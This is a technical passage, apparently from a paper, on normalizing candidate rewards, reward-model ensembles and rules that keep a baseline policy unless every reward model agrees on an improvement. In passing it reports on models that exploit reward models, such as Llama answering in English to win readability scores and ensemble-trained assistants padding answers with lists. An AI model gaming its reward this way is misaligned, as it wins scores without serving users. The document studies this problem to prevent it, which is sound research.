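A slack of 0.5 may be a large loss under one reward model and a trivial one under another, because reward models score on different scales. Developers often normalize the candidate rewards, shifting and rescaling them to make their values comparable. Normalization can't change which policies meet the unanimity requirement, but it can change how much loss a given slack permits and which permitted policy a developer picks.

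To see why, replace a candidate reward $r$ with $ar+b$, where $a$ is positive. The constant $b$ cancels, as before, and multiplying by $a$ multiplies the gain:

$$g_{ar+b}(\pi)=a\,g_r(\pi).$$

Normalization preserves the sign of every gain, so it does not cause or end collapse. It changes only the weights in a blocking mixture. In the example with four reward models, the mixture 0.4 R1 + 0.6 R4 blocked every improvement on the medium-length answer M. If R4's scores were ten times as large, weights of 20/23 on R1 and 3/23 on R4 would block the same changes.

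Adding a constant $b$ to the reward can change a policy's gain over the baseline in one case, when the developer adds it at every step and episodes vary in length. The two policies may then collect it a different number of times. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, the baseline takes ten steps and a new policy takes five. Ignoring discounting, the new policy gains 5. If the developer adds 2 to the reward for every step, the returns become 10 for the baseline and 5 for the new policy, and the gain becomes −5. The same can happen with a language model rewarded for each token. Adding the constant once per episode avoids the problem.

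### Where scale and offsets matter

Scale affects the choice among policies that pass. With only R1 and R2 as candidates, an assistant that chooses at random between the long answer L and the short answer S passes if it gives L between 20% and 67% of the time. A developer who maximises the smallest gain picks one point in this range, and the point depends on the units:

| Scores used | Chance of L | Gain under R1 | Gain under R2 |
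|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38% | +0.88 | +0.88 |
| R1 multiplied by 10 | 23% | +0.13 | +1.32 |
| R2 multiplied by 10 | 60% | +2.00 | +0.20 |

Each gain is measured in its reward's original units. Multiplying one reward by ten makes its gain look larger, so the optimization focuses on raising the other reward's gain. Adding the rewards has the opposite effect, because the reward with the larger scale dominates the total.

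Slack is also measured in the units of a particular reward. With all four reward models and a slack of 0.5, the assistant could give L with probability 0.125 and gain 0.5 under R1. If R4 is multiplied by ten, L's loss under R4 becomes 40, so the same slack permits L only with probability 0.0125, and the gain under R1 falls to 0.05. Dividing R4 by ten instead would be like allowing a slack of 5 under the original R4, which is enough that R4 would no longer limit L. Tail averages also depend on scale, but a rule that requires an improvement under three of the four candidates does not, because it uses only the signs of the gains.

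Offsets matter when a developer maximises the smallest return instead of the smallest gain. Suppose M returns 10 under R1 and 0 under the other three:

| Answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Smallest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (baseline) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 14 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| S | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The developer would choose S, although it loses 1 under R1. R1's returns are so high that they are never the smallest, so the offset has the same effect as ruling R1 out. If M returned 10 under R4 instead, the developer would choose the policy that is best with R4 ruled out.

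Reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$ for prompt $x$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the data don't determine the offset. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that if the members of an ensemble have different offsets, the minimum and median of their scores are "meaningless".

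They add a training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also pulls scores towards zero, so that an ensemble's spread reflects uncertainty rather than drift. These terms place zero near the average answer in the training data, which may be better or worse than the baseline's average. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the problem more directly by subtracting a reference policy's return inside the worst-case calculation. If that policy is the baseline, the result is the gain over it.

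### Choosing a zero point

A developer who plans for the worst case without a baseline policy still has to choose a zero point. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues faced this choice with a simulated robot in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treat the designer's written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. In their main example, the designer tests a reward on a map with grass, dirt and a target but no lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so the written reward is not reliable evidence about lava. The robot therefore infers a probability distribution over the weights, draws a sample from it, and takes the route with the highest reward under the worst weights in the sample. It was much less likely to enter lava on new maps than a robot that took the written reward literally.

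A route's reward is $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ lists its features and $w$ their weights. The zero point of each feature is usually arbitrary, and Hadfield-Menell et al. use an example with two actions to show how this can cause problems. If someone shifts the features so that the second action's are all zero, that action has a reward of zero under every set of weights. The robot then picks it unless the first action is better under all of them. The shift has made the second action the baseline and required unanimity to depart from it. That would be sensible if the second action were the existing policy, but here it became the baseline through an arbitrary choice about how to encode the features.

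They tried three reference points:

| Reference point | What is subtracted under weights $w$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Reward of the starting state | The robot tends to stay put if very uncertain |
| Training behaviour | Average reward of what the written reward led to in training | The robot tends to repeat that behaviour |
| All routes | $\log\int e^{w\cdot\phi(\xi)}\,d\xi$, over every route $\xi$ | The robot takes a route that compares well with the alternatives |

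Normalizing against the training behaviour worked best in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the training and test maps were similar, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Of the three reference points, the training behaviour is the closest to a baseline policy, but it comes from a different environment. On a map where no route could reproduce it, every available route might have a negative worst case, which would leave the robot without a safe default.

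Whether the worst weights were chosen at each step or once for the whole route had a larger effect than the reference point. Choosing them at each step was more reliable, even though it allows the correct reward to differ from step to step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that the stepwise choice compensated for their small sample of weights, because a single sampled set rarely penalised every dangerous kind of terrain at once.

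### Choosing a unit

Subtracting the baseline's return settles the offset but leaves the scale as it was. The usual methods are:

| Method | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Centre on the baseline | $g_r(\pi)$ | Doesn't change the scale |
| Divide by the standard deviation | $g_r(\pi)/\sigma_r$ | Magnifies noise if $\sigma_r$ is small |
| Divide by the range | $g_r(\pi)/(\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')-\min_{\pi'}J_r(\pi'))$ | Depends on policies nobody would use |
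| Remove shaping, then rescale | $c(r)/n(c(r))$ | Hard to estimate from samples |

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the baseline, which the bound for correlated proxies also uses. If the baseline always gives M, $\sigma_r$ is zero and the method fails. If the baseline gives L and S 1% of the time each, a slack of half a standard deviation under each reward model lets the developer raise L by about 5 percentage points at M's expense. If the baseline gives them 0.01% of the time each, the same slack allows about 0.5 points, so a more consistent baseline makes the rule ten times stricter even though the harm from giving L hasn't changed.

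Dividing by the range expresses a gain as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. For R1 to R4, the ranges are 5, 3, 4 and 4.5, and a slack of 1% of the range permits L about 1.1% of the time, with R4 as the limiting candidate. If there were a fourth possible answer that nobody would ever choose, and R4 scored it 1,000 below M, R4's range would become 1,000.5. A slack of 1% would then be about 10, and R4 would no longer limit L. The developer also has to find the best and worst policies for each candidate, and learned reward models are often least reliable at such extremes.

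The last method addresses a problem that arises in tasks with many steps. A shaping term changes a reward to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and $s'$ is the next state. In a task that never ends, the added terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the first state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so no gain changes. But the rewards in individual states can change enormously, and with them any standard deviation that a developer calculates from those rewards.

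Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove such terms before comparing rewards. One of their formulas is

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\bigr]-V^{\pi}(s),$$

where $S'$ is the random next state and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return of some policy $\pi$ from state $s$. They allow any policy here. If it is the baseline, $c(R)$ measures how much better each action is than the baseline's usual behaviour in that state, and a policy's return under $c(R)$ is exactly its gain. The formula therefore centres the reward as well. The second step divides by a measure of size, $n$, such as the vector's length or the range. A reward that is zero after the first step stays at zero.

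Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance between two rewards treated this way is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically. Estimates of this distance can be much too high, however. In a simulated robot arm, they compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was zero, but the estimate was about 0.90, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite. They think this happens because the calculation adds up absolute values, so all noise increases the estimate. A developer who used such estimates to remove duplicates from a candidate set could miss many of the duplicates.

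None of these units measures how much a loss matters to people. After normalization, a reward for politeness and a reward for correct medical advice could both have a range of 1, but few patients would want the same slack on each. A developer can reasonably use a statistical unit when the rewards are several guesses at a single goal, but if they represent different goals, someone has to judge how much a loss on each matters.

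### Training on several rewards

Much recent work on normalization concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method for language models. For each prompt, GRPO scores a group of the model's answers, subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Developers with several rewards often add them first and normalize the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward that varies most then dominates training. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the normalized total are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalizing each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

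They tested this on translation from English to Japanese, with one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability:

| Model | Accuracy: before training, add first, normalize first | Readability: before training, add first, normalize first |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66, 0.62, 0.69 | 0.70, 0.86, 0.76 |
| Qwen | 0.67, 0.65, 0.67 | 0.66, 0.74, 0.67 |
| Llama | 0.65, 0.60, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.90, 0.69 |

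Adding the rewards before normalizing them lowered accuracy for all three models. In one example, Llama returned a simple English sentence instead of Japanese, and it scored 0.99 for readability. Normalizing each reward before adding left every model at least as good as before on both scores, and the same was true of two models that translated into Chinese. These policies would therefore meet the unanimity requirement on the test scores, although some of the gains are only 0.01. The method doesn't guarantee this, because it still maximises a sum, which can rise when one reward falls if the normalized gain on the other is larger.

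*Two is better than one* (2026) found the same problem. Adding two rewards before normalizing lowered accuracy, and one reward had roughly ten times as much influence on training as the other. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that adding first also discards information. With two yes-or-no rewards and two answers, if one answer earns 0 in total and the other earns 1, GRPO gives them normalized values of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same values if the second answer earns 2. Normalizing each reward before adding gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case.

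Even with separate normalization, the weights may not determine which rewards a model prioritizes. Liu and colleagues found that a model often concentrates on the easiest reward regardless of its weight. They had more success when they counted the easy reward only if the harder one reached a threshold, which replaces the choice of a weight with a constraint.

One drawback of dividing by each group's standard deviation is that it can amplify noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without the division when rewards were noisy and close together, and little difference when they were sparse and free of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the training signal's error, and this bound rises as the reward variance falls. All else equal, a standard deviation one tenth as large makes the bound 100 times as high.

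Developers usually add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the standard deviation. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses this constant to stabilise rewards that are almost the same for every answer. The constant prevents division by zero, but it limits the magnification of noise only if it is about as large as the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.0001, dividing by their sum still magnifies differences 99-fold.

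The division may also be worth keeping. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that it acts as an adaptive step size, and Liu and colleagues found that one of their two rewards did not improve properly when they removed it.

The second drawback matters more for the unanimity requirement. GRPO divides by a different number for each prompt, so the candidate is no longer the original reward times a constant. Suppose a change gains 3 on one prompt and loses 1 on another, equally common prompt, for an average gain of 1. If the standard deviations are 6 and 1, the normalized gains are +0.5 and −1, which average −0.25, so the change now fails. Unlike a single scale for each reward, scaling by prompt can therefore cause collapse or hide it. A developer who tests a trained policy against the baseline should use one fixed scale per candidate, regardless of how rewards were scaled in training.

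### Transforming rewards before adding them

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, go beyond shifting and rescaling. They choose a reference score $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ for each reward and prompt, and train on

$$\sum_i\log\sigma\bigl(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the log of the probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference on that quality. If judgements of the qualities are independent, the sum is the log of the probability that people would prefer the answer on all of them.

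Suppose one answer would beat the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% of the time on harmlessness, and another would beat it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% of the time on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same total. The transformed scores rank the first answer higher because it has an 81% chance of being better on both qualities, compared with 45% for the second.

The transformed score rises almost one for one with the raw score far below the reference and soon levels off above it. If the baseline's answer is the reference, another answer's transformed score can exceed the baseline's by at most $\log 2\approx0.69$ on each reward. With two rewards, no gain on one can therefore make up for a raw loss of more than 1.1 on the other. The sum is a softer version of the unanimity requirement, which allows no loss on any reward. With R1 and R2, L still scores slightly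 higher than M in total, despite its loss of 1 under R2.

The unanimity requirement would be stricter if applied to the transformed rewards than to the originals. Relative to M, L now gains 0.675 under R1 and loses 0.620 under R2, while S loses 0.620 under R1 and gains 0.566 under R2. No random choice between L and S improves on M under both transformed rewards, whereas the original rewards allowed a gain of 7/8 under each. The transformation reduces gains more than losses, as a concave utility function does, so it can cause a collapse to the baseline that shifting and rescaling cannot.

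Wang and colleagues trained a small version of the PaLM 2 language model to be helpful and harmless. They set the reference for helpfulness at the 75th percentile of the original model's scores for each prompt. A lower reference makes a reward level off sooner and gives it less influence, so choosing references replaces choosing weights. At every distance from the original model, training on the transformed rewards produced more answers that beat the original's median on both qualities than training on the best weighted sum did. A larger reward model judged the answers, but it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward model used in training, so the two models could share some errors.

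The two parts of the method were also tested separately, for helpfulness alone. Centring alone made no difference, as expected, since it only adds a constant for each prompt. The log-sigmoid without centring made results worse because it used an arbitrary zero as the reference.

The transformation also depends on the scale of the rewards, but Bradley–Terry scores have a natural unit. A difference of 1 means people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, so scores from different models are comparable if the models are well calibrated. A score difference still measures how consistently people prefer an answer, not how much the choice matters. For example, almost everyone may prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, even though the mistake does little harm.

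### Scale in the definition of the set

Scale can also determine which rewards are in the candidate set. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) represents a reward as a weighted sum of features from the last layer of a reward model. The candidates are all the weights within a distance $b$ of the estimated weights $\hat\phi$, where the distance allows more error in directions that the training data cover poorly. The objective subtracts the reward of reference answers before taking the worst case over the candidates, and also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

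Let the reference answers come from the baseline, let $h$ be the difference between the two policies' average features, and choose coordinates in which the distance is ordinary length. Without the penalty, a policy's smallest gain is then

$$\hat\phi\cdot h-b\,\|h\|.$$

The first term is never larger than $\|\hat\phi\|\,\|h\|$, so if $b$ is at least $\|\hat\phi\|$, no policy can have a positive smallest gain. At $b = \|\hat\phi\|$, the ball of candidates just reaches the zero reward. If $b$ is any larger, the ball also contains small rewards in every direction, including opposed pairs, so no policy can improve on any baseline under every candidate.

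The amount of caution therefore depends on the ratio $b/\|\hat\phi\|$, which is the sine of the largest angle between the estimate and any candidate. If $\|\hat\phi\|=2$ and $b=1$, the angle is 30 degrees, and the test for a safe change is the one Karwowski and colleagues derived for angles. Halving the estimated weights while leaving $b$ at 1 makes the ball reach zero, so no guaranteed gain is possible. Doubling them instead reduces the angle to about 14 degrees. A developer who copies a value of $b$ from another project could cause a collapse, or remove most of the intended caution, just because the two reward models use different units.

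Rescaling every candidate to the same length can help if the set consists of arbitrarily small copies of one reward, as in an earlier example. The copies then become a single reward, and any improvement under it makes the guaranteed gain positive. Rescaling doesn't help when the ball extends past zero, because the rescaled set contains a reward in every direction. In that case, the developer needs a smaller $b$, which takes more data or a lower confidence level.

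## What keeping the baseline costs, and when it is justified

If the unanimity requirement leaves a developer with the baseline, users miss any improvement that another policy would have brought. The size of this forgone improvement depends on the true reward, $r^*$. Passing over a policy $\pi$ costs its gain under that reward, $g_{r^*}(\pi)$, so the most that keeping the baseline can cost is

$$\max_{\pi}J_{r^*}(\pi)-J_{r^*}(\pi_0).$$

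Keeping the baseline means forgoing any extra return that the best policy would earn under the true reward. This shortfall is small if the baseline is nearly optimal for the true reward, however much the candidates conflict, but it can be large if the baseline is poor. The developer can't tell which is the case from a guaranteed gain of zero, which means only that the shortfall is zero under some mixture of the candidates. The true reward may be far from that mixture.

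In the example with four reward models, the cost of keeping the medium-length answer M varies by a factor of eight:

| True reward | Most that keeping M can cost | Most that a change can lose |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4 | 1 |
| R2 | 2 | 1 |
| R3 | 1 | 3 |
| R4 | 0.5 | 4 |

A developer doesn't know which row applies. Researchers can measure the lost reward in experiments because they choose the true reward themselves or use a larger reward model in its place. In Karwowski and colleagues' artificial tasks, for instance, stopping before any candidate's return could fall meant losing between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average.

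### Caution with reward-model ensembles

Most of the evidence from language models concerns a related rule that scores each answer by the lowest score any member of an ensemble gives it. The best-known experiments are from 2023 and used models far smaller than today's.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of people, to label which of two answers was better. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. The five models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training data.

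The researchers then used the ensemble to improve a small language model with two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates many answers to a prompt (up to 12,500 in this study) and keeps the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the model itself. For each method, they tried the ensemble's mean score, its minimum score, and its mean score minus a penalty for disagreement.

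In best-of-n sampling, the 7-billion-parameter model's final scores were about 30% higher for the ensembles than for a single reward model when the verdicts were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy verdicts, selecting hard on the mean eventually made the answers worse, while the more cautious methods, the minimum and the disagreement penalty, avoided this. With PPO, the minimum worked best alongside a penalty for moving away from the original model. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to avoid a decline, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which limited its performance considerably.

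A cautious rule can raise the true return as well as protect it, because optimising against a single reward model favours answers that the model scores too highly. However, Coste and colleagues warn that using the minimum score across reward models can sometimes lower performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that it usually did, compared with the mean. They trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, and turned each into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for every task and model size. Some five-member ensembles combined models with different pretraining, and others combined models that differed only in fine-tuning. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected answer to one from the original language model. The researchers used their largest ensembles to select from 64 summaries or 32 helpful answers.

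| Score used for selection | Summaries | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Same pretraining, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

In every comparison here, the minimum beat a single reward model but lost to the mean, by up to 2.4 percentage points. With the smallest reward models and different pretraining, it was slightly ahead on summaries (72.7% against 72.1%). The larger reward model learned from the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) still chose the minimum over the mean, on the grounds that it copes better with uncertainty from limited data and is simpler to implement.

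More recent work explains why neither rule wins everywhere. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single cautious score,

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr],$$

where the average is over the members of the ensemble. It describes an opponent who shifts weight towards the members with low scores and pays a price for doing so, with $\beta$ setting the price. If $\beta$ is very large, the opponent can't afford to shift anything and the score is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the score approaches the minimum.

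Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the minimum is −1. The formula gives 0.43 at $\beta=1$ and −0.68 at $\beta=0.2$. A penalty on disagreement approximates the formula well when the scores follow a bell curve, but here it would give −2.6 at $\beta=0.2$, below all ten scores. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the minimum suits a developer who thinks the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong. Otherwise, it discards the information in the other nine scores.

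Researchers still use the minimum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds its training objective on the lowest reward in an ensemble and a penalty for leaving the reference policy. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) reports a clear benefit in planning the movements of a simulated four-legged robot. Using the minimum during updates and the median when evaluating plans did much better than using the median and the maximum, respectively. The experiment shows that optimism was harmful, but not whether the minimum would have beaten the mean.

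### Why the minimum is a different rule

Unlike requiring an improvement on the baseline, taking the minimum over an ensemble does not compare policies with the baseline. It can therefore favour a policy that does worse than the baseline under some reward model, as it did in the earlier example where R1's scores were never the lowest.

The minimum can also be stricter than the unanimity requirement, even if the developer first subtracts the baseline's score. It picks the worst reward model separately for each answer, whereas the unanimity requirement averages over answers first. For a single prompt,

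$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\min_i r_i(y)\ \le\ \min_i\sum_y\pi(y)\,r_i(y).$$

With only R1 and R2, the long answer L and the short answer S each have a lowest score of −1 relative to M, so choosing the answer with the highest minimum score keeps M. But choosing between L and S at random can give an expected gain of 7/8 over M under each model.

The ensemble experiments don't show how often the unanimity requirement would leave a language model unchanged, because their policies all moved away from the original model and no test stopped them if one ensemble member scored them below it. Liu and colleagues' five simulated tasks are more relevant. In each task, a developer who insisted on a guarantee would have missed an improvement.

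### Requiring no loss on any objective

Satija and colleagues tested the requirement itself, using several objectives instead of several candidate rewards for one objective. Besides the hospital data, they used 10-by-10 grids in which an agent had to reach the opposite corner quickly and avoid pits. The baseline mixed the best policy with random movement. The agent learned only from recorded journeys, between 10 and 2,000 of them, and couldn't try out moves itself. A run counted as a failure if the new policy was worse than the baseline on either objective.

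Policies that maximised a weighted sum of the two rewards often failed, however many journeys they learned from. Adding a check against the estimated model of the grid reduced failures, but they were still common when there was little data. The two methods that also allowed for estimation error kept the failure rate below the 10% target across 100 random grids, and they improved more on the baseline as the amount of data grew.

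When the researchers added more kinds of pit, each with its own penalty, they could find settings that improved on the baseline with up to 17 rewards. With more than 17, both methods became very conservative, and returning the baseline became the best choice. This test used only ten random grids for each number of rewards.

Limited data can't explain much of this for the first method, which restricts how far the policy may deviate from the baseline. That method's allowance for error barely grows with the number of rewards. A more likely cause is that it forbids a loss on any reward in any state. With four actions in each square, the agent has only three independent ways to change its behaviour there. For 17 unrelated rewards, Wendel's formula gives only a 0.2% chance that some change in a given square would improve all of them. The pit penalties are related, so this is a rough guide at best.

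In the hospital study, the same method stayed close to the clinicians' policy when it maximised survival alone, and the reason is instructive. Its deviation limit is

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\bigl|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s)\bigr|\ \le\ \epsilon,$$

where $e(s,a)$ is large for treatments with few records. Satija and colleagues report results at many values of $\epsilon$ and estimate each return in two ways. A lower penalty is better.

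| $\epsilon$ | Survival return | Penalty, first estimate | Penalty, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clinicians' policy) | 64.78 | 13.58 | 13.58 |
| 0.01 | 66.11 | 13.42 | 13.46 |
| 0.1 | 73.70 | 12.30 | 13.80 |
| 1 | 84.03 | 15.54 | 12.17 |
| No limit | 91.62 | 15.18 | 13.56 |

Of the non-zero limits tested, 0.01 is the largest at which both estimates put the penalty below the clinicians'. Requiring both estimates to meet that standard would have meant accepting a survival gain of 1.33. Equal weights with no deviation limit, though, did about as well as the method with a safety allowance, giving a survival return of 86.77 and a penalty of 2.53. A policy that maximises survival alone tends to push the penalty up to the constraint's limit, where a small estimation error is enough to break the constraint.

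The researchers tried four settings: survival alone, the penalty alone, both, and neither. The deviation-limit method stayed within three points of the clinicians' survival return in two of them. The method with a safety allowance trains one policy, blends it with the clinicians' policy in ten proportions, and returns the clinicians' policy if no blend passes its test. It probably returned the clinicians' policy in the same two settings.

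The forgone improvement may be smaller than estimated. In 722 of the 750 groups of similar patient states, clinicians usually gave no vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The policy with the highest estimated survival recommended them in 562 of those 722 groups, and more than half of those recommendations were for high doses. The constrained policy with equal weights recommended them in only 93. Because clinicians had rarely tried such treatments in these states, the records contain little evidence about them. Part of the apparent gain of 33 from ignoring the constraint could therefore be an estimation error.

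### Inertia as a principle of choice

Economists have studied the same rule as a theory of how people choose. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), Truman Bewley considered a person who can't settle on one probability distribution and has a set of them. The person prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. This leaves many pairs of options incomparable, so Bewley added an inertia assumption, that the person keeps the status quo unless they prefer an alternative.

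A probability distribution over candidate rewards defines a weighted average of them. If the set of distributions contains every possible one, Bewley's rule requires a gain under each candidate, which is one version of the unanimity requirement. With a smaller set, the rule is more permissive.

Inertia is a separate assumption, since incomparability alone would also permit switching from M to S. One argument for inertia is that a series of such switches can do harm. Suppose another medium-length answer scores 0.2 less than M under all four reward models. A developer could switch from M to S, which is incomparable with M, and later from S to the worse medium-length answer, which is incomparable with S. The assistant would end up worse than it started under every candidate. Inertia prevents this, but the developer could also prevent it by keeping a record of past policies and never adopting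 one that is worse than an earlier policy under every candidate. That rule would still allow the developer to try S.

Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok derived a similar rule from axioms in *Rational Choice with Status Quo Bias* (2005). They consider choices from a finite set of options, one of which may be the status quo.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Removing some options doesn't change which of the rest a person chooses, as long as a chosen one remains |
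| Dominance | If a person would leave the status quo for an option, and would choose that option from the full set without a status quo, they choose it from the full set |
| Status-quo irrelevance | A status quo that loses to every alternative has no effect on the choice |
| Status-quo bias | An option that a person would choose anyway is their only choice when it is the status quo |

The first row combines two of their axioms. They prove that anyone who satisfies these axioms behaves as if they rated the options on one or more criteria and discarded every option worse than the status quo on any of them. If no options remain, the person keeps the status quo. Otherwise, they choose the remaining option with the highest overall rating. With candidate rewards as the criteria and total gain as the overall rating, this is the tie-breaking method described earlier, except that it doesn't randomise.

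The theorem shows that the rule is coherent, so favouring the status quo is not simply a mistake. It doesn't show that a developer should use the rule, because a person with a single criterion, such as expected reward, also satisfies all the axioms if no two options tie. The axioms allow a veto for each candidate reward but don't require one, so the developer still has to argue for the vetoes.

They also don't determine where to start, which matters in the example because every policy is Pareto-optimal under the four reward models. A developer therefore keeps whichever policy it starts with, whether that is M, L, or a random choice among the three. Two companies with the same evidence and the same reward models could go on giving their users opposite answers. Each would keep its baseline whether it had chosen it carefully or just happened to train that model first.

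### When the reasons for caution hold

The guarantee behind the unanimity requirement assumes that the true reward is one of the candidates or a mixture of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the candidates' scores can't confirm this assumption. They split each candidate's score into the true quality of the answer, a constant for the prompt, and an error. If every candidate overrated long answers by the same amount, the scores would be the same as if long answers really were that much better. A developer needs outside evidence to tell these cases apart, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

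Adding judges doesn't remove a shared error. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges leaves 60% of the error variance of a single judge, and averaging a hundred still leaves 50.5%. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, training on judges with shared errors led to lists in about half of the assistant's answers, compared with 8% of the answers in the human preference data, and doubled the length of summaries. Every judge in the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so they would probably have met the unanimity requirement.

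This is a reason to distrust only the changes that pass, because the baseline's gain is zero under every reward, including rewards that nobody thought of. To keep the baseline, a developer needs to believe that the candidates blocking the change have a real chance of being right. If R1 is just a badly trained model, keeping the baseline protects nobody, and the assistant forgoes a gain of at least 0.5 on every prompt by not switching to S.

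Under the unanimity requirement, R1 has the same veto whether its probability is 50% or one in a million. This would be reasonable if the developer had no trustworthy information about probabilities, but few developers are in that position. They usually know, for example, which reward models better predict human choices on new data. They also judge probabilities when they choose the candidate set, since leaving a reward out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

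Bewley's framework also covers a developer who can't give exact probabilities but is confident that R1's is at most 1/4. The worst distribution for S then puts 1/4 on R1 and 3/4 on R4, and S's expected gain is $-0.25+0.375=0.125$. S therefore has a positive expected gain under every distribution within that bound, so the choice no longer collapses to the baseline. The guarantee now covers only the expected gain, and S still loses 1 if R1 is right.

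How much this loss matters depends on how the developer weighs harm against missed improvement. The earlier limit of 1/3 on R1's probability $q$ counted the two equally. If each unit of loss counts as $k$ units of gain, switching to S is worthwhile whenever

$$q<\frac{1}{1+2k}.$$

At $k=10$ the limit is just under 5%. No finite $k$ reduces it to zero, so the unanimity requirement treats a loss as infinitely worse than a missed gain of the same size. That seems excessive for most changes to a chatbot's style. The requirement is easier to defend when a wrong change could kill someone or be impossible to reverse, although in those cases the large possible loss already counts heavily against the change in an ordinary calculation of expected reward.

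The case for keeping the baseline is weaker when a change can be reversed. A developer who monitors results and can undo a bad change within a week risks a week's losses, while the loss from a missed improvement continues for as long as the developer keeps the baseline. If R1 is right, M forgoes 4 on every prompt.

None of this helps if the baseline itself does serious harm. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, the cost model rated 45% of the baseline's answers as unsafe. A requirement never to do worse than such an assistant offers its users little protection, and if one reward model rates every change as worse, the assistant will keep giving unsafe answers. The same applies in a hospital whose standard treatment is poor. Patients still die under it, and calling it the safe option hides the fact that keeping it is also a decision. Clinicians' established practice usually has evidence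 behind it, which is a good reason to trust it as a baseline, but there may be no such evidence for an early version of a language model.

A policy that stays close to the baseline also does not always remain safe when training resumes. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines reasoning models trained first on fixed data, with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and then online against an ensemble of three reward models. It reports that more conservative initial training worsened the models' exploitation of reward models on answers unlike those the reward models were trained on. This contradicts developers' common assumption that a stronger penalty in the first stage makes the second safer. The evidence concerns training near a reference policy. A developer who keeps the baseline and does no further training avoids the problem, but most developers continue training.

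### Other rules on the same example

Two common alternatives give up the veto. One maximises the average reward over the candidates. The other is minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall. They disagree with each other as well as with the unanimity requirement:

| Rule | Policy | Gain under R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Average gain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
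| Equal-weight average | S | −1 | +2 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.625 | 5 |
| Minimax regret | L 5/11, S 1/11, M 5/11 | +1.73 | −0.27 | −1.27 | −1.77 | −0.40 | 2.27 |

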